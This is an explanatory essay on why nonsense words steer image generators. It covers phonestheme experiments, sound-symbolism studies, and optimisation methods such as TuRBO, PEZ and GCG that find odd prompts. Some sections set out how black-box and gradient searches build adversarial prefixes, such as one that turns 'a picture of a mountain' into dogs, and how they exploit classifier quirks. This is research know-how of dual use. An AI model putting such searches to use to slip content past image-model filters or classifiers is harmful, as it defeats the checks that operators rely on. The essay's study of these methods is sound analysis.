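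Fraser doesn't report a score for "crungus", but the mean, median and spread of the four known words fit only one set of results: 16, 14, 8 and 5 matching pictures out of 16. "Mushroom" had the 16, so "crungus" had 14, 8 or 5. At least one of "goblin" and "fungus" must have scored 8 or lower, although both are ordinary words for things that are easy to draw, so a low score doesn't mean that a word has no meaning for the model.

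### How often would pictures match by chance?

If words had no effect, each picture's closest match would be a random pick from the other 5,663 pictures, 15 of which come from the same word. Purity@1 would then average 15/5,663, or about 0.003. Even the consonant strings averaged about 50 times that, so arbitrary letters influence what Stable Diffusion draws.

The influence is very uneven, though. The consonant strings' mean of 0.141 means that 113 of their 800 pictures matched. Their median is zero, so at least 26 of the 50 strings had no matches, and all 113 came from the remaining 24 or fewer. A typical consonant string therefore has no recognisable identity, but a minority have a strong one, including "wtxmtb", which scored a perfect 1.0.

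These figures provide a base rate for arbitrary strings, which the argument about DALL-E 2 lacked, though they come from a different model. Three of the 150 strings in the two random groups (2%) scored 1.0. At that rate, someone who tried 50 strings would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that was perfectly consistent by this measure. Kelly and the discoverers of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" could easily have tried that many.

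The shared seeds complicate the comparison with chance, because the starting noise affects a picture's layout and colours. When a word has little effect, the closest match to its picture may well be one of the 353 pictures made with other words from the same seed. This pushes the scores of weak words towards zero and may help explain the consonant strings' median. Purity@1 therefore partly measures whether a word affects the picture more than the seed does. Using different seeds for every word would prevent these same-seed matches.

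The phonestheme words also share parts, with each opening appearing in an average of 20 words and each ending in 25. If two words with the same ending both produce robots, their pictures may match, which lowers both words' scores even though each word is consistent. The true advantage of the phonestheme words could therefore be larger than 0.16. But the overlap also means that the 200 words aren't 200 independent tests, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than "once in 100,000" suggests.

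A word can also be consistent without being distinctive. In Kanada's test of the same model, random letters often produced birds. If ten strings in the pool always produced similar birds, all ten could score close to zero. The score can also be too high, because each picture needs only one close match. Sixteen pictures made up of eight unrelated pairs would score 1.0 without a common subject. Fraser describes a single subject for each of the most successful words, but nobody else judged the pictures, and Fraser acknowledges that human ratings would strengthen the results.

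Fraser also ranks the clusters, but the ranking could be entirely noise. Words with cr- had the highest mean of the ten openings (0.473) and words with gl- the lowest (0.273), while the endings ranged from 0.452 for -ling to 0.295 for -ix. Fraser suggests this is because -ling and -oid bring creatures to mind, whereas gl- evokes light in general. However, scores within the phonestheme group have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a mean of 20 words has a standard error of about 0.07. Ten random groups of this size would differ about as much as the ten openings do, and the same is true of the endings.

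### Did sound alone produce the best words?

Seven phonestheme words scored 1.0. Fraser checked each for a real source and excluded four:

| Word | Pictures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| drudgea | News and media imagery | Excluded because of the Drudge Report, a news site |
| crashor | Not described | Excluded because it contains "crash" |
| skogum | Forests | Excluded because *skog* is Swedish for "forest" |
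| groomus | Weddings and grooming | Excluded because it contains "groom" |
| snudgeoid | Robots like the Transformers | Kept |
| crashax | Dune buggies | Kept |
| broomix | Characters in the style of French and Belgian comics | Kept |

According to Fraser, the last three get their subjects from phonesthemes alone. But "crashor" was excluded because it contains "crash", and so does "crashax". Fraser divides "crashax" into cr-, -ash- and -ax, and takes all three as hints of violent motion and machinery. The simpler explanation is that the word "crash" led the model to draw a vehicle. Similarly, "broomix" contains "broom", as "groomus" contains "groom". The word "broom" doesn't explain the comic-book style of "broomix", which Fraser attributes to -ix recalling Asterix and Obelix. Those are the names of particular characters, so on this explanation the style comes from a fragment of a known name,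 like the pieces of bird names in "Apoploe".

If the rule against real words applied equally to all seven, only "snudgeoid" would remain. It contains "nudge", which has no obvious connection to robots, but it ends like "android" and "humanoid". Fraser's list of clusters includes "robotic" among the associations of -oid, which fits the pictures of robots. The explanation for sn- is less convincing, because the list connects it with the nose and mouth, sneaking and quick motion, while the account of "snudgeoid" adds a mechanical connotation from "snick" and "snap". Counting the robots in pictures for the other 25 words ending in -oid would show whether that ending is enough to produce them.

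The consonant string "wtxmtb" also weakens the claim. Fraser attributes its perfect score to an accident of the tokenizer and says that one such hit among 50 strings, a rate of 2%, is to be expected. At that rate, 200 phonestheme words should produce four accidental hits, more than the three that survived the check.

The difference in group means is better evidence than the individual words, and it does not depend on the perfect scores. The two random strings with perfect scores also turned out to have real sources (the *gopis* are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and Coxen's fig-parrot is an Australian bird). Without those two strings and the four excluded words, the means are still 0.358 and 0.193. But Fraser looked for real sources only among the words and strings with perfect scores. The dictionary filter removed words like "fungus" but not invented words that contain a real word. Of the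 100 ways to join an opening to a middle, about 25 already spell an English word, including "gloom", "skunk", "slump", "sloth" and "broth".

English words hidden inside the phonestheme words could explain most of their advantage over random strings. If a quarter of the phonestheme words contained a real word and scored 0.67, like the known words, and the rest scored 0.21, like the random strings, the mean would be about 0.33. The observed mean is 0.37.

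The scores for the sl- and cr- words count against this. Eight of the ten combinations that start with sl- are English words, yet the sl- words scored below average (0.324). The cr- words scored highest, although "crash" is the only familiar word among their combinations. The difference may be partly because "slog", "slunk" and "slung" are much harder to draw than a broom or a crash. Comparing the mean scores of the 200 words with and without a real word inside them would settle the question without generating new pictures.

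### Sound and spelling

Fraser describes the experiment as a test of how a prompt sounds, but Stable Diffusion receives the prompt as tokens, which don't record that "c" and "k" can be pronounced alike. The text encoder may not even receive the cluster cr- as a unit. If the tokenizer treats "crash" as one piece, the encoder receives a real word at the start of "crashax" rather than the phonestheme cr-. Fraser only guesses at how the tokenizer splits the words.

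Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no pronunciation-based encoder like the one Matsuhira and colleagues used for nonwords. But English spelling carries some information about sound, so an encoder could learn the associations of cr- from the spelling of "crash", "crush" and "crumble". For most words, the result would look the same as if it had learned them from sound. One could test which matters by respelling a successful word so that it sounds the same, such as "krashaks" for "crashax". If the dune buggies disappear, the effect depends on the letters rather than the sound.

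The research on "kiki" and "bouba" has the same ambiguity. Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested words like "kitaki" and "bodubo". When they averaged their scores by letter, the "sharp" consonants separated almost perfectly from the "round" ones. They say their results don't show whether the models associate shapes with letters or have some deeper grasp of pronunciation.

Their main measure used CLIP both to define "sharp" and to judge the pictures, so they added a check that didn't use CLIP. A program counted corners in 32,400 pictures, 50 for each word. Pictures for the sharp words averaged 12.75 corners, and those for the round words averaged 11.47. With so many pictures, this difference of about 11% is very unlikely to be luck, but it is far too small to notice in a single picture.

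Alper and Averbuch-Elor also considered whether Stable Diffusion had learned about the famous experiment. They found little about it in the training data, and prompts that described it produced nothing relevant. Ordinary English is a more likely source. When they ran their test on four models trained only on text, the two larger ones told sharp words from round ones about as well as CLIP did, while the two smaller ones were close to chance. So a model can pick up these associations from how English words are spelled and used. *What does Kiki look like?* suggests that such regularities, including phonesthemes, may have produced the whole effect.

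### When the test starts from a picture

The effect mostly disappears when a model has to choose a word for a given shape. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of drawings that differed only in whether curves or straight lines joined the same points. A model succeeded on a pair only if it chose a "round" word for the curved shape and a "sharp" word for the jagged one. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives such as "curved" and "spiky", but were mostly at chance level with invented words, usually because they chose the same few words whatever the picture showed.

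GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in *What does Kiki look like?*. When the researchers asked it to name shapes using a fixed set of syllables, it produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones. It did better with single syllables, giving round shapes significantly more "round" sounds.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also point to a failed replication. Iida and Funakura applied Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method to Japanese models and did not find the expected effect, even though Japanese speakers showed the strongest effect of 25 language groups in an earlier experiment. This may be because Japanese has words like *pocha-pocha* ("chubby") and *puyo-puyo* ("fat"), in which the supposedly sharp sound "p" goes with round things. The result fits a model that has learned the vocabulary of one language much better than it fits a model that links sounds to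 shapes as people do.

These results can all be true if the association is real but weak. It shows up in an average over hundreds of words and thousands of pictures but disappears when each individual choice has to be right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that tokenization weakens it by splitting words into pieces that no longer have the intended associations. An effect this small might make an invented object slightly more angular, but it can't explain why all 16 pictures of "crashax" show a dune buggy.

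### Do people and models understand nonsense alike?

*Signal in Noise* (2022) notes that different people can also interpret the same invented word in similar ways. If a model shared those interpretations, users could predict what it would draw for a made-up word.

Most of the evidence on this comes from language models, and it is mixed. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared large language models with people on Italian made-up words and found that the models had little of the sensitivity to parts of words that guides human judgments. But fastText, a much simpler system that represents words by their letter sequences, predicts those judgments reliably, which fits the idea that tokenization hides useful information. However, *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) used three commercial models to screen pairs of nonwords before showing them to people, which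 works only if the models can partly predict human answers.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, tested four models that accept both text and audio. They built 2,930 short words from sounds whose associations earlier researchers had measured in people, and asked the models to judge the words on 19 scales, such as big versus small. The models beat the baseline on 13 of the scales (68.4%). Nineteen coin tosses would give 13 or more heads about 8% of the time, so this count alone is not strong evidence. The highest correlation with people's pattern of scores across the scales was 0.579, and larger models did not match people more closely than smaller ones.

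With recorded speech, the gap between people and models is clearer. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, asked eight speech models to rate how round and how pointed 536 spoken nonsense words seemed. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, compared with about 0.84 between two halves of the human group. Three models' ratings had no significant correlation with people's. People's ratings depended most on how a word's energy is spread between low and high frequencies, and no model relied on this to a similar degree.

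One model in that study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched "bouba" to the round shape and "kiki" to the pointed one every time, although its ratings of the other words were only moderately like people's (0.39). Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the two famous words. Any nonsense word can gain a meaning once people write about it. Pictures labelled "Crungus" have been online since June 2022, so a newer model that draws a hairy monster for the word may have learned it from captions, as it would learn "goblin".

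A picture can also give a nonsense word its meaning. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed models an object with an invented name, asked whether altered versions could have the same name, and collected 2,400 judgments from people on the same question. Models and people agreed that changes of shape matter most, but the models accepted the name for many objects that people rejected. Agreement about a word taught with a picture doesn't show whether its spelling suggests a meaning, so a fair test of spelling needs words that neither the people nor the model have seen with a picture.

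Fraser's three words would suit such a test. One could ask English speakers to match "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix" with the pictures of robots, dune buggies and comic characters. Someone who guesses has a one in six chance of getting all three right. If most people succeed, Stable Diffusion is probably using clues that any reader of English can see, such as "crash" and "-oid". If they fail, the words have a consistent effect on the model that people can't infer from the spelling.

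## How can a search that sees only the pictures find a nonsense prompt?

People found "Crungus" and the bird phrase by looking at what odd strings produced. A computer can also search for tokens that produce a chosen subject. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, which cites "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as an example of a strange prompt. In a search for prompts that produce dogs, they found the prefix "turbo lhaff✓". "A picture of a mountain" normally produces a mountain, but with this prefix in front of it, Stable Diffusion consistently produced dogs.

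This was a black-box search, meaning that it entered prompts and scored the resulting pictures without using the image model's weights. Any customer of a commercial image generator has the same access.

### The problem in symbols

Let M(p) be the distribution of pictures that a model generates from a prompt p with different seeds, and let the loss ℓ(R) be a number that is low when a picture R shows the target. The search then tries to find

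p* = the allowed prompt p that minimises E[ℓ(R)], with R drawn from M(p)

where E is the average over all the pictures the prompt could produce. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Maus and colleagues generated five pictures per prompt and averaged those.

They computed the loss with ResNet18, a small image classifier that gives each picture a probability for each of 1,000 classes from the photo collection ImageNet. The loss is −log of the target class's probability, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6.

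The logarithm gives failed pictures a very large loss. Suppose that five pictures from prompt A have dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.02 and 0.01, while all five from prompt B have 0.2. The average loss is 1.84 for A and 1.61 for B, so the search would keep B, even though A gives a clear dog three times out of five and B may never give one.

Most optimisation methods change the input slightly, check whether the loss falls, and continue in a promising direction. Tokens can't be changed slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "turbo" and "argon". Trying every prompt is also impractical, because Stable Diffusion's list of 49,408 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token prompts. People with access to the inside of the text encoder can compute gradients, which show how to change a prompt to lower the loss, but a black-box search can't use them.

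### Searching between the tokens

DebugML's *adversarial prompts*, a blog post by the same researchers, explains their way around the problem. Each token's embedding has 768 numbers here, and the search can move freely through the space between the embeddings. With four tokens, it has 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers to adjust. Each round goes as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes four vectors.
2. A projection step replaces each vector with the nearest allowed token, measured by straight-line distance.
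3. Stable Diffusion generates five pictures from the resulting text.
4. ResNet18 scores the pictures, and the optimiser uses their average loss to choose its next proposal.

In a toy version of the projection, each token has two numbers instead of 768. The token "kal" is at (0, 0), "mud" is at (1, 0) and "zeb" is at (0, 1). A proposal at (0.8, 0.3) is nearest to "mud". Moving it to (0.7, 0.4) leaves the prompt unchanged, since "mud" is still the nearest token. At (0.4, 0.7) the token becomes "zeb". So the search space is continuous, but the loss is flat in most places and jumps where the nearest token changes.

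The projection requires a vector for every token, and it helps only if tokens with nearby vectors tend to have similar effects. The vectors could come from any openly available embedding, so the method doesn't need access to the image model's own.

### Two ways to choose the next prompt

Maus and colleagues compared two optimisers. The simpler one, Square Attack, comes from research on fooling image classifiers. The original version (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) alters a square patch at a random place in a photograph and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Squares suit classifiers whose filters process small neighbourhoods of pixels.

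The numbers in a token's vector have no such neighbourhoods, so only the random search carries over to prompts. At each step, the adapted version picks about a tenth of the 3,072 numbers, tries several sets of random new values for them, and keeps the best set if it does at least as well as the current values. This changes all four tokens' vectors at once, replacing an average of 77 numbers in each.

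The other optimiser is trust-region Bayesian optimisation, or TuRBO. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untested point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then tests points whose predicted scores are good, or uncertain enough to be worth checking, and refits the model with the new scores.

With thousands of dimensions, nearly the whole space is uncertain, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses up its evaluations exploring it. Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, addressed this by searching only inside a box, called the trust region, around the best point so far. The box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. If it gets too small, the search starts again with a new box.

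Eriksson and colleagues tested TuRBO on problems with up to 200 dimensions, far fewer than 3,072. Maus and colleagues added a small neural network that condenses the 3,072 numbers to 64 before the statistical model uses them.

TuRBO should also handle noise better than a simple random search. Five pictures give only a rough score, so a random search can get stuck on a prompt that scored well once by luck. TuRBO's statistical model combines the scores of many prompts, so one lucky score has less influence.

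### Three tasks and two measures of success

The searches had three tasks:

1. **Any tokens.** The prompt can contain anything, including the target's name.
2. **No tokens related to the target.** For dogs, this rules out tokens such as "puppy" and "labrador".
3. **Nonsense before a contrary prompt.** The search adds tokens in front of "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean", and these tokens must again be unrelated to the target.

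A search could try up to 5,000 prompts (25,000 pictures) in each of the first two tasks and up to 10,000 prompts (50,000 pictures) in the third. It stopped early after 1,000 prompts without progress in the first two tasks, or 3,000 in the third.

The "majority" measure counts a search as successful if ResNet18 assigns most of the five pictures to the target class. The "beats the name" measure requires the prompt found by the search to have a lower loss than the obvious prompts, which are the class name alone and "a picture of a" plus the name. Maus and colleagues dropped the second measure for the third task because the name is no longer a strong baseline when a contrary prompt follows it.

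They used ordinary ImageNet classes and also broader ones such as "wolf", which covers timber wolves, white wolves, red wolves and coyotes. These are the shares of searches that succeeded:

| Task | Classes | Optimiser | Majority | Beats the name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 400 ordinary | TuRBO | 18.5% | 36.8% | 10.5% |
| | | Square Attack | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0% |
| | 150 broad | TuRBO | 42.0% | 61.3% | 36.0% |
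| | | Square Attack | 12.7% | 23.3% | 7.3% |
| No related tokens | 12 ordinary | TuRBO | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| | | Square Attack | 8.3% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| | 20 broad | TuRBO | 60.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| | | Square Attack | 0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Before a contrary prompt | Ordinary | TuRBO | 25.0% | – | – |
| | | Square Attack | 0% | – | – |
| | Broad | TuRBO | 37.3% | – | – |
| | | Square Attack | 0% | – | – |

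One entry must be wrong, because Square Attack can't have met both criteria for 10% of the broad classes in the second task if it met the majority criterion for none. The error doesn't affect the main comparison, since TuRBO was well ahead on the majority criterion throughout.

### Why the easiest task has the lowest scores

Maus and colleagues chose the classes for the second task, which banned the related tokens, from those in which a search had already succeeded with unrestricted tokens. The rise in TuRBO's majority rate for ordinary classes, from 18.5% to 58.3%, therefore doesn't show that the ban made the task easier. For these classes the fair comparison is with 100%, so the ban prevented about four in ten successes.

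If the classes that failed with every token available would also have failed with fewer, the overall success rate in the second task would be about 18.5% × 58.3%, or 11%, for ordinary classes and about 25% for broad ones. These are rough guesses, because a search involves luck and might succeed on a second run. The samples are also tiny, and seven successes in 12 classes are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 85%.

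The 18.5% is surprisingly low, because each of the 400 ordinary classes has a single-token name that the search could use. TuRBO passed the majority test for only 74 of them. It may often have failed to find the name among 49,408 tokens.

In other cases, the name itself probably works poorly, which makes it easy to beat. For 105 of the 400 classes, TuRBO found a prompt that beat the name but still didn't put most of the pictures in the target class, so the name can't have done very well either. Stable Diffusion may draw something else for the word, or it may draw the right thing in a way that ResNet18 assigns to a similar class.

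### How unrelated are the tokens?

Maus and colleagues tested every token alone as a prompt and banned any whose pictures had an average log probability above −3 for the target class, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. This took a lot of computing, so they used only 32 classes.

The rule guarantees that no single token does the job alone. It doesn't guarantee that the tokens are unrelated to the target in the ordinary sense, as some of the results show:

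| Optimised tokens | Text that follows | Target |
|---|---|---|
| turbo lhaff✓ | a picture of a mountain | Dog |
| pegasus yorkshire wwii taken | a picture of the ocean | Aircraft |
| fiji players hormoncaine | a picture of a mountain | Ballplayer |
| louisiana argon hilton deta | None | Lizard |

The tokens for a ballplayer include "players". Pegasus is a winged horse, and photographs from the Second World War often show aircraft, so a person asked what "pegasus" and "wwii" have in common might well think of planes. The individual tokens produced no aircraft, but together they narrow down the subject, much like the roots in Millière's "flyosus wingensis".

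The lizard and dog prompts are more mysterious, although "lhaff" shares its first three letters with the Lhasa apso, a dog breed with its own ImageNet class. This may be a coincidence. One could check by replacing "lha" with other letters and counting the dogs in the resulting images.

Most of these tokens are also real words. The search usually finds a nonsense phrase in which only a few parts, such as "lhaff" and "hormoncaine", look like made-up words. Maus and colleagues only show each token alone, so it is unclear whether "pegasus wwii" would have been enough.

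### A majority of five, according to one classifier

Three pictures out of five is a modest standard, because even if the five are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the prompt's true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

They may not be a random sample, though, because the search picks its winner from thousands of prompts. Daras's words that scored four out of ten have the same selection problem. If 1,000 of the prompts in a run each show the target in only 10% of their pictures, we would expect eight or nine to pass by luck.

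For the examples in the paper, Maus and colleagues generated pictures with 200 denoising steps instead of the 25 used in the search, and ResNet18 still assigned them to the target class. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only a handful of prompts, with about three pictures for each.

A search that depends on one classifier can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a search designed to do this. It looks for prompts whose pictures are misclassified but still get a high CLIP similarity score with a caption such as "a photo of a cat". *UNBOX* (2026) studies a classifier using almost the same loop as Maus and colleagues. It searches for readable descriptions whose pictures raise the classifier's score for a chosen class.

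A high score could therefore reflect a quirk of either model. Readers can see the dogs for themselves in the mountain example, but a second classifier or a few human judges would have been a useful check on the overall success rates.

### Does an optimised prompt mean something, as a word does?

When Hilton used the bird phrase alone, it produced birds every time, and Fraser generated 16 pictures for each invented word. By comparison, an optimised prompt that passes the majority test has shown little consistency across seeds.

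Its resistance to other words is more impressive. The supposed word for bugs produced grandmothers when Hilton added "cartoon" or "painting", while "turbo lhaff✓" overrides a request for a mountain. However, the search optimised that prefix for the exact words that follow it. Nobody reports whether it also turns "a picture of the ocean" or "a cartoon of a mountain" into a dog. An easy test would be to put each successful prefix in front of 20 new prompts and count how often the intended subject still appears.

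The results support one of Daras and Dimakis's claims, the conjecture that their phrases were adversarial examples. Maus and colleagues showed that short strings with surprising effects exist for many subjects and that a program can find them. We can infer little from this about how common such strings are. TuRBO learns from each score, so we can't tell from its successes how many of 5,000 random four-token prompts would have succeeded. Maus and colleagues included a random baseline when they applied the method to a language model, but they reported none for pictures.

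### Later searches with harmless targets

A search can score pictures by colour without a classifier. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) searched for Stable Diffusion prompts that give very red, green or blue pictures. They measured redness as R − 0.5G − 0.5B, where R, G and B are the picture's total red, green and blue. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best prompts in a population into new ones. The search started from prompts that people had written, and a language model combined them. Each run tested 5,000 prompts, as many as Maus and colleagues allowed in their first two tasks.

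For comparison, Meyerson and colleagues also combined prompts by cutting two of them and joining the parts into a jumble of words. This did worse than the language model but was still competitive, because text-to-image models tolerate bad grammar and nonsense. The best prompt for each colour contained "background", a sensible word for filling a picture with one colour. But they used the same seed for every picture, so a winning prompt for red might give a much less red picture with another seed.

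More recent searches often aim to reproduce a given picture. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) set up nearly the same problem as Maus and colleagues, but they score each prompt by how similar its pictures are, on average, to the target picture. A model that processes both images and text writes ten descriptions of the target, then combines and corrects them over several rounds, comparing them with the target. The search tested only 60 prompts on the image model FLUX.2-klein-4B and reproduced pictures better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

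It produces prompts in ordinary English, so a black-box search doesn't have to end in nonsense. Maus and colleagues got nonsense because their optimiser combined tokens without regard to grammar and, in two of the tasks, couldn't use the obvious words.

Generating pictures for every candidate takes a lot of computing, so some methods avoid it. EmbGA, the genetic algorithm in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), also projects vectors to the nearest tokens, but it scores a candidate by comparing its text embedding with the embeddings of a fixed set of pictures. A candidate with a good score may still not produce good pictures. Williams (2024) compared several methods that optimise CLIP similarity in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. The methods did raise the similarity, but captions from an ordinary captioning program often produced pictures closer to the originals.

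Nonsense prompts can have a practical use. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that mislead one particular model, so that customers can check whether an online service runs the model it advertises. The method identified models with over 90% accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that genetic algorithms and similar methods often struggled because the same prompt gets a different score each time. To deal with this, the researchers scored prompts in groups and relied on the differences within each group.

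Their search also favours tokens that interact, meaning that two tokens' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The same measure of interaction could be applied to "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken". A high value would mean that the aircraft come from the combination, while a low value would mean that each token separately makes aircraft slightly more likely.

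## What prompts does optimisation against the text encoder find?

If a text encoder's weights are public, an algorithm can search for prompts using gradients, which are unavailable to a black-box search. Daras and Dimakis suggested using gradient-based methods on CLIP to find absurd prompts that produce a chosen picture in DALL-E 2. PEZ, the best-known method of this kind for images, appeared in February 2023. Its prompts usually mix recognisable words for the subject with nonsense.

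### Leaving out the image generator

Ideally, the gradient would come from the finished picture, but that means tracing the calculation back through every denoising step. For 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1, this takes about 750 gigabytes of memory, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*. The usual shortcut is to leave out the image generator and use CLIP's two encoders. The loss for a prompt P and a target picture x is

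L = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

where f(P) is the prompt's CLIP embedding, g(x) is the picture's, and cos is their cosine similarity. The picture's embedding has to be computed only once, so each step of the search needs just the text encoder.

### How PEZ works

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, designed PEZ to find a short prompt for a given picture. It starts with the vectors of some randomly chosen tokens and repeats four steps:

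1. Find the nearest real token to each vector, but keep the vector as well.
2. Compute the loss for the real tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the real tokens.
4. Use this gradient to update the stored vectors.

After the last round, PEZ outputs the tokens nearest to the stored vectors.

The toy tokens from the black-box search show why this method keeps the vectors. The token "mud" is at (1, 0) and "zeb" is at (0, 1). Suppose the stored vector is at (0.8, 0.3). The nearest token is "mud", so the prompt contains "mud", and the gradient there shifts the vector by (−0.2, +0.2) each round. After one round, the vector is at (0.6, 0.5) and "mud" is still the nearest token. After two, it is at (0.4, 0.7) and the token changes to "zeb". A method that reset the vector to the nearest token every round would keep moving from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) and back, so the token would never change.

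Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 pictures from each of four collections: web images (LAION), everyday photographs (MS COCO), celebrity portraits (Celeb-A) and AI-generated art (Lexica.art). They ran 3,000 rounds per picture and gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder as the CLIP model they had optimised against. A larger CLIP model, which played no part in the search, scored how similar the new pictures were to the originals:

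| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Reset to real tokens every round | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Free vectors, never turned into tokens | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

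CLIP Interrogator captions a picture and adds phrases from a bank of about 100,000. PEZ scored nearly as well on most collections with about a tenth of the tokens. Keeping the stored vectors improved the scores by less than 0.01, so it isn't the main reason for PEZ's success. The simpler method can move from one token to another if its steps are large enough, but Wen and colleagues found that it needed careful tuning.

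The free vectors did much worse than PEZ, even though CLIP and Stable Diffusion share a text encoder. One likely reason is that the CLIP score depends on a single vector for the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion also uses the vectors of the separate tokens. A prompt can therefore be very close to a subject in CLIP without making Stable Diffusion draw it well.

### Why the prompts are hard to read

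The loss does not reward grammar, spelling or sense. Eight tokens allow more than 10³⁷ different prompts, and only a tiny fraction of these are readable English, so the prompt with the lowest loss is almost certainly unreadable. Grammar also takes up room in a short prompt, because a token used for "the" could have been used for "campfire".

Optimisation with a different objective can produce readable prompts. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) combines CLIP's score with a language model and produces clear prompts. *EDITOR* (2025) also recovers ordinary English. For an image generated from "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", it found "an astronaut rides on a horse in space".

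Some of the nonsense probably fits quirks of the score rather than the picture. When Wen and colleagues allowed more tokens, the loss kept falling, but the pictures stopped improving at about 16 tokens. Williams found that every method that optimised CLIP similarity produced prompts with a higher similarity to the pictures than the prompts used to generate them.

### Shortlisting swaps with GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers devised in 2023 for attacks on language models, always works with real tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if one token replaced another:

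estimated change in loss = (new token's vector − old token's vector) · gradient

Suppose the gradient at "mud" is (0.2, −0.2). Replacing "mud" with "zeb" changes the vector by (−1, +1), so the estimated change in loss is −0.4. For the token "kal", at (0, 0), the estimate is −0.2. These estimates can be wrong because the gradient may change between "mud" and the new token. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, then picks a random batch from it, computes the exact loss for each candidate, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

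A 20-token prompt has nearly a million possible single-token swaps. In Williams's comparison, GCG tested 512 of them per step. Surprisingly, its prompts produced pictures about as close to the originals as those from a random search that tested the same number of swaps without a gradient. Both methods hardly improved after the first 25 steps. PEZ improved more slowly but ended up with prompts that gave closer pictures. The gradient evidently helped PEZ, but exact testing of 512 candidates may have made it mostly unnecessary for GCG.

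Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for this kind of search, used GCG to recover prompts for two pictures they had made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their loss is the similarity with a minus sign, so −0.508 means a similarity of 0.508:

| Tokens | Prompt for the first picture | Loss | Loss for the second picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | tiny cup floating cat dragon | −0.508 | −0.532 |
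| 10 | minimteal figurhipcat %- photoshoot lullaby dragonacup | −0.568 | −0.596 |
| 15 | porcelain dal dragoncoffee ': nyofeline tiny bluefpinkmade cozy float stok img | −0.616 | −0.589 |
| 20 | tiny slee : float portfolio nicolas interrupted hellmert edelkitty oypink foto dragonpotteracup gor cafeblue | −0.627 | −0.663 |

The five-token prompt for the second picture was "vfx poland candles compositions hedgehog". The ten-token prompt kept the hedgehog and the candlelight but added "online casino nirvana".

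More tokens generally gave a better score, but 15 tokens did slightly worse than 10 for the second picture, so the search doesn't reliably find the best prompt. Two pictures are far too few to estimate how often the method works. Ben-Tov and Sharif show a new picture for each prompt but don't score how well it matches the original.

### What the prompts are made of

The shortest prompt in the table consists entirely of real words. The longer ones look stranger, but much of the strangeness arises because a token without an end-of-word mark joins the next one. The resulting made-up words have fairly obvious sources. "Dragonacup" contains "dragon" and "cup", and "edelkitty" contains "kitty". These strings resemble Millière's macaronic words, although nobody designed them.

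Wen and colleagues describe the same mixture. One of their prompts contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of the target picture, and others contained emojis. *POET* (2025), which applied a similar method to sets of pictures, also produced mostly readable prompts with a few gibberish words. The readable words tended to describe what the pictures had in common.

In one of Williams's examples, the words are less directly related to the target, a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. PEZ found "goofy smiling scary creepy" along with "orc" and "loki", among tokens such as "newmlb". GCG found "trees" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series based on the game Dungeons & Dragons. CLIP could easily have learned to connect "criticalrole" with goblins from captions, though the word seems unrelated to someone who doesn't know the series. Some of the apparent nonsense in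 other prompts may have similar sources.

When somebody types a string like "dragonacup", the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from those the search chose. If the typed prompt works less well than the original tokens, this difference may be the reason.

### Can the nonsense be removed?

If the real words account for most of a prompt's effect, deleting the others should make little difference. The evidence from image models supports this, but mostly indirectly. *User-friendly Image Editing with Minimal Text Input* (2023) used PEZ prompts to edit pictures and found that longer prompts tended to include redundant tokens. Four tokens gave the best results of the lengths tested. Kaplan and colleagues found that ordinary prompts also contain many redundant tokens.

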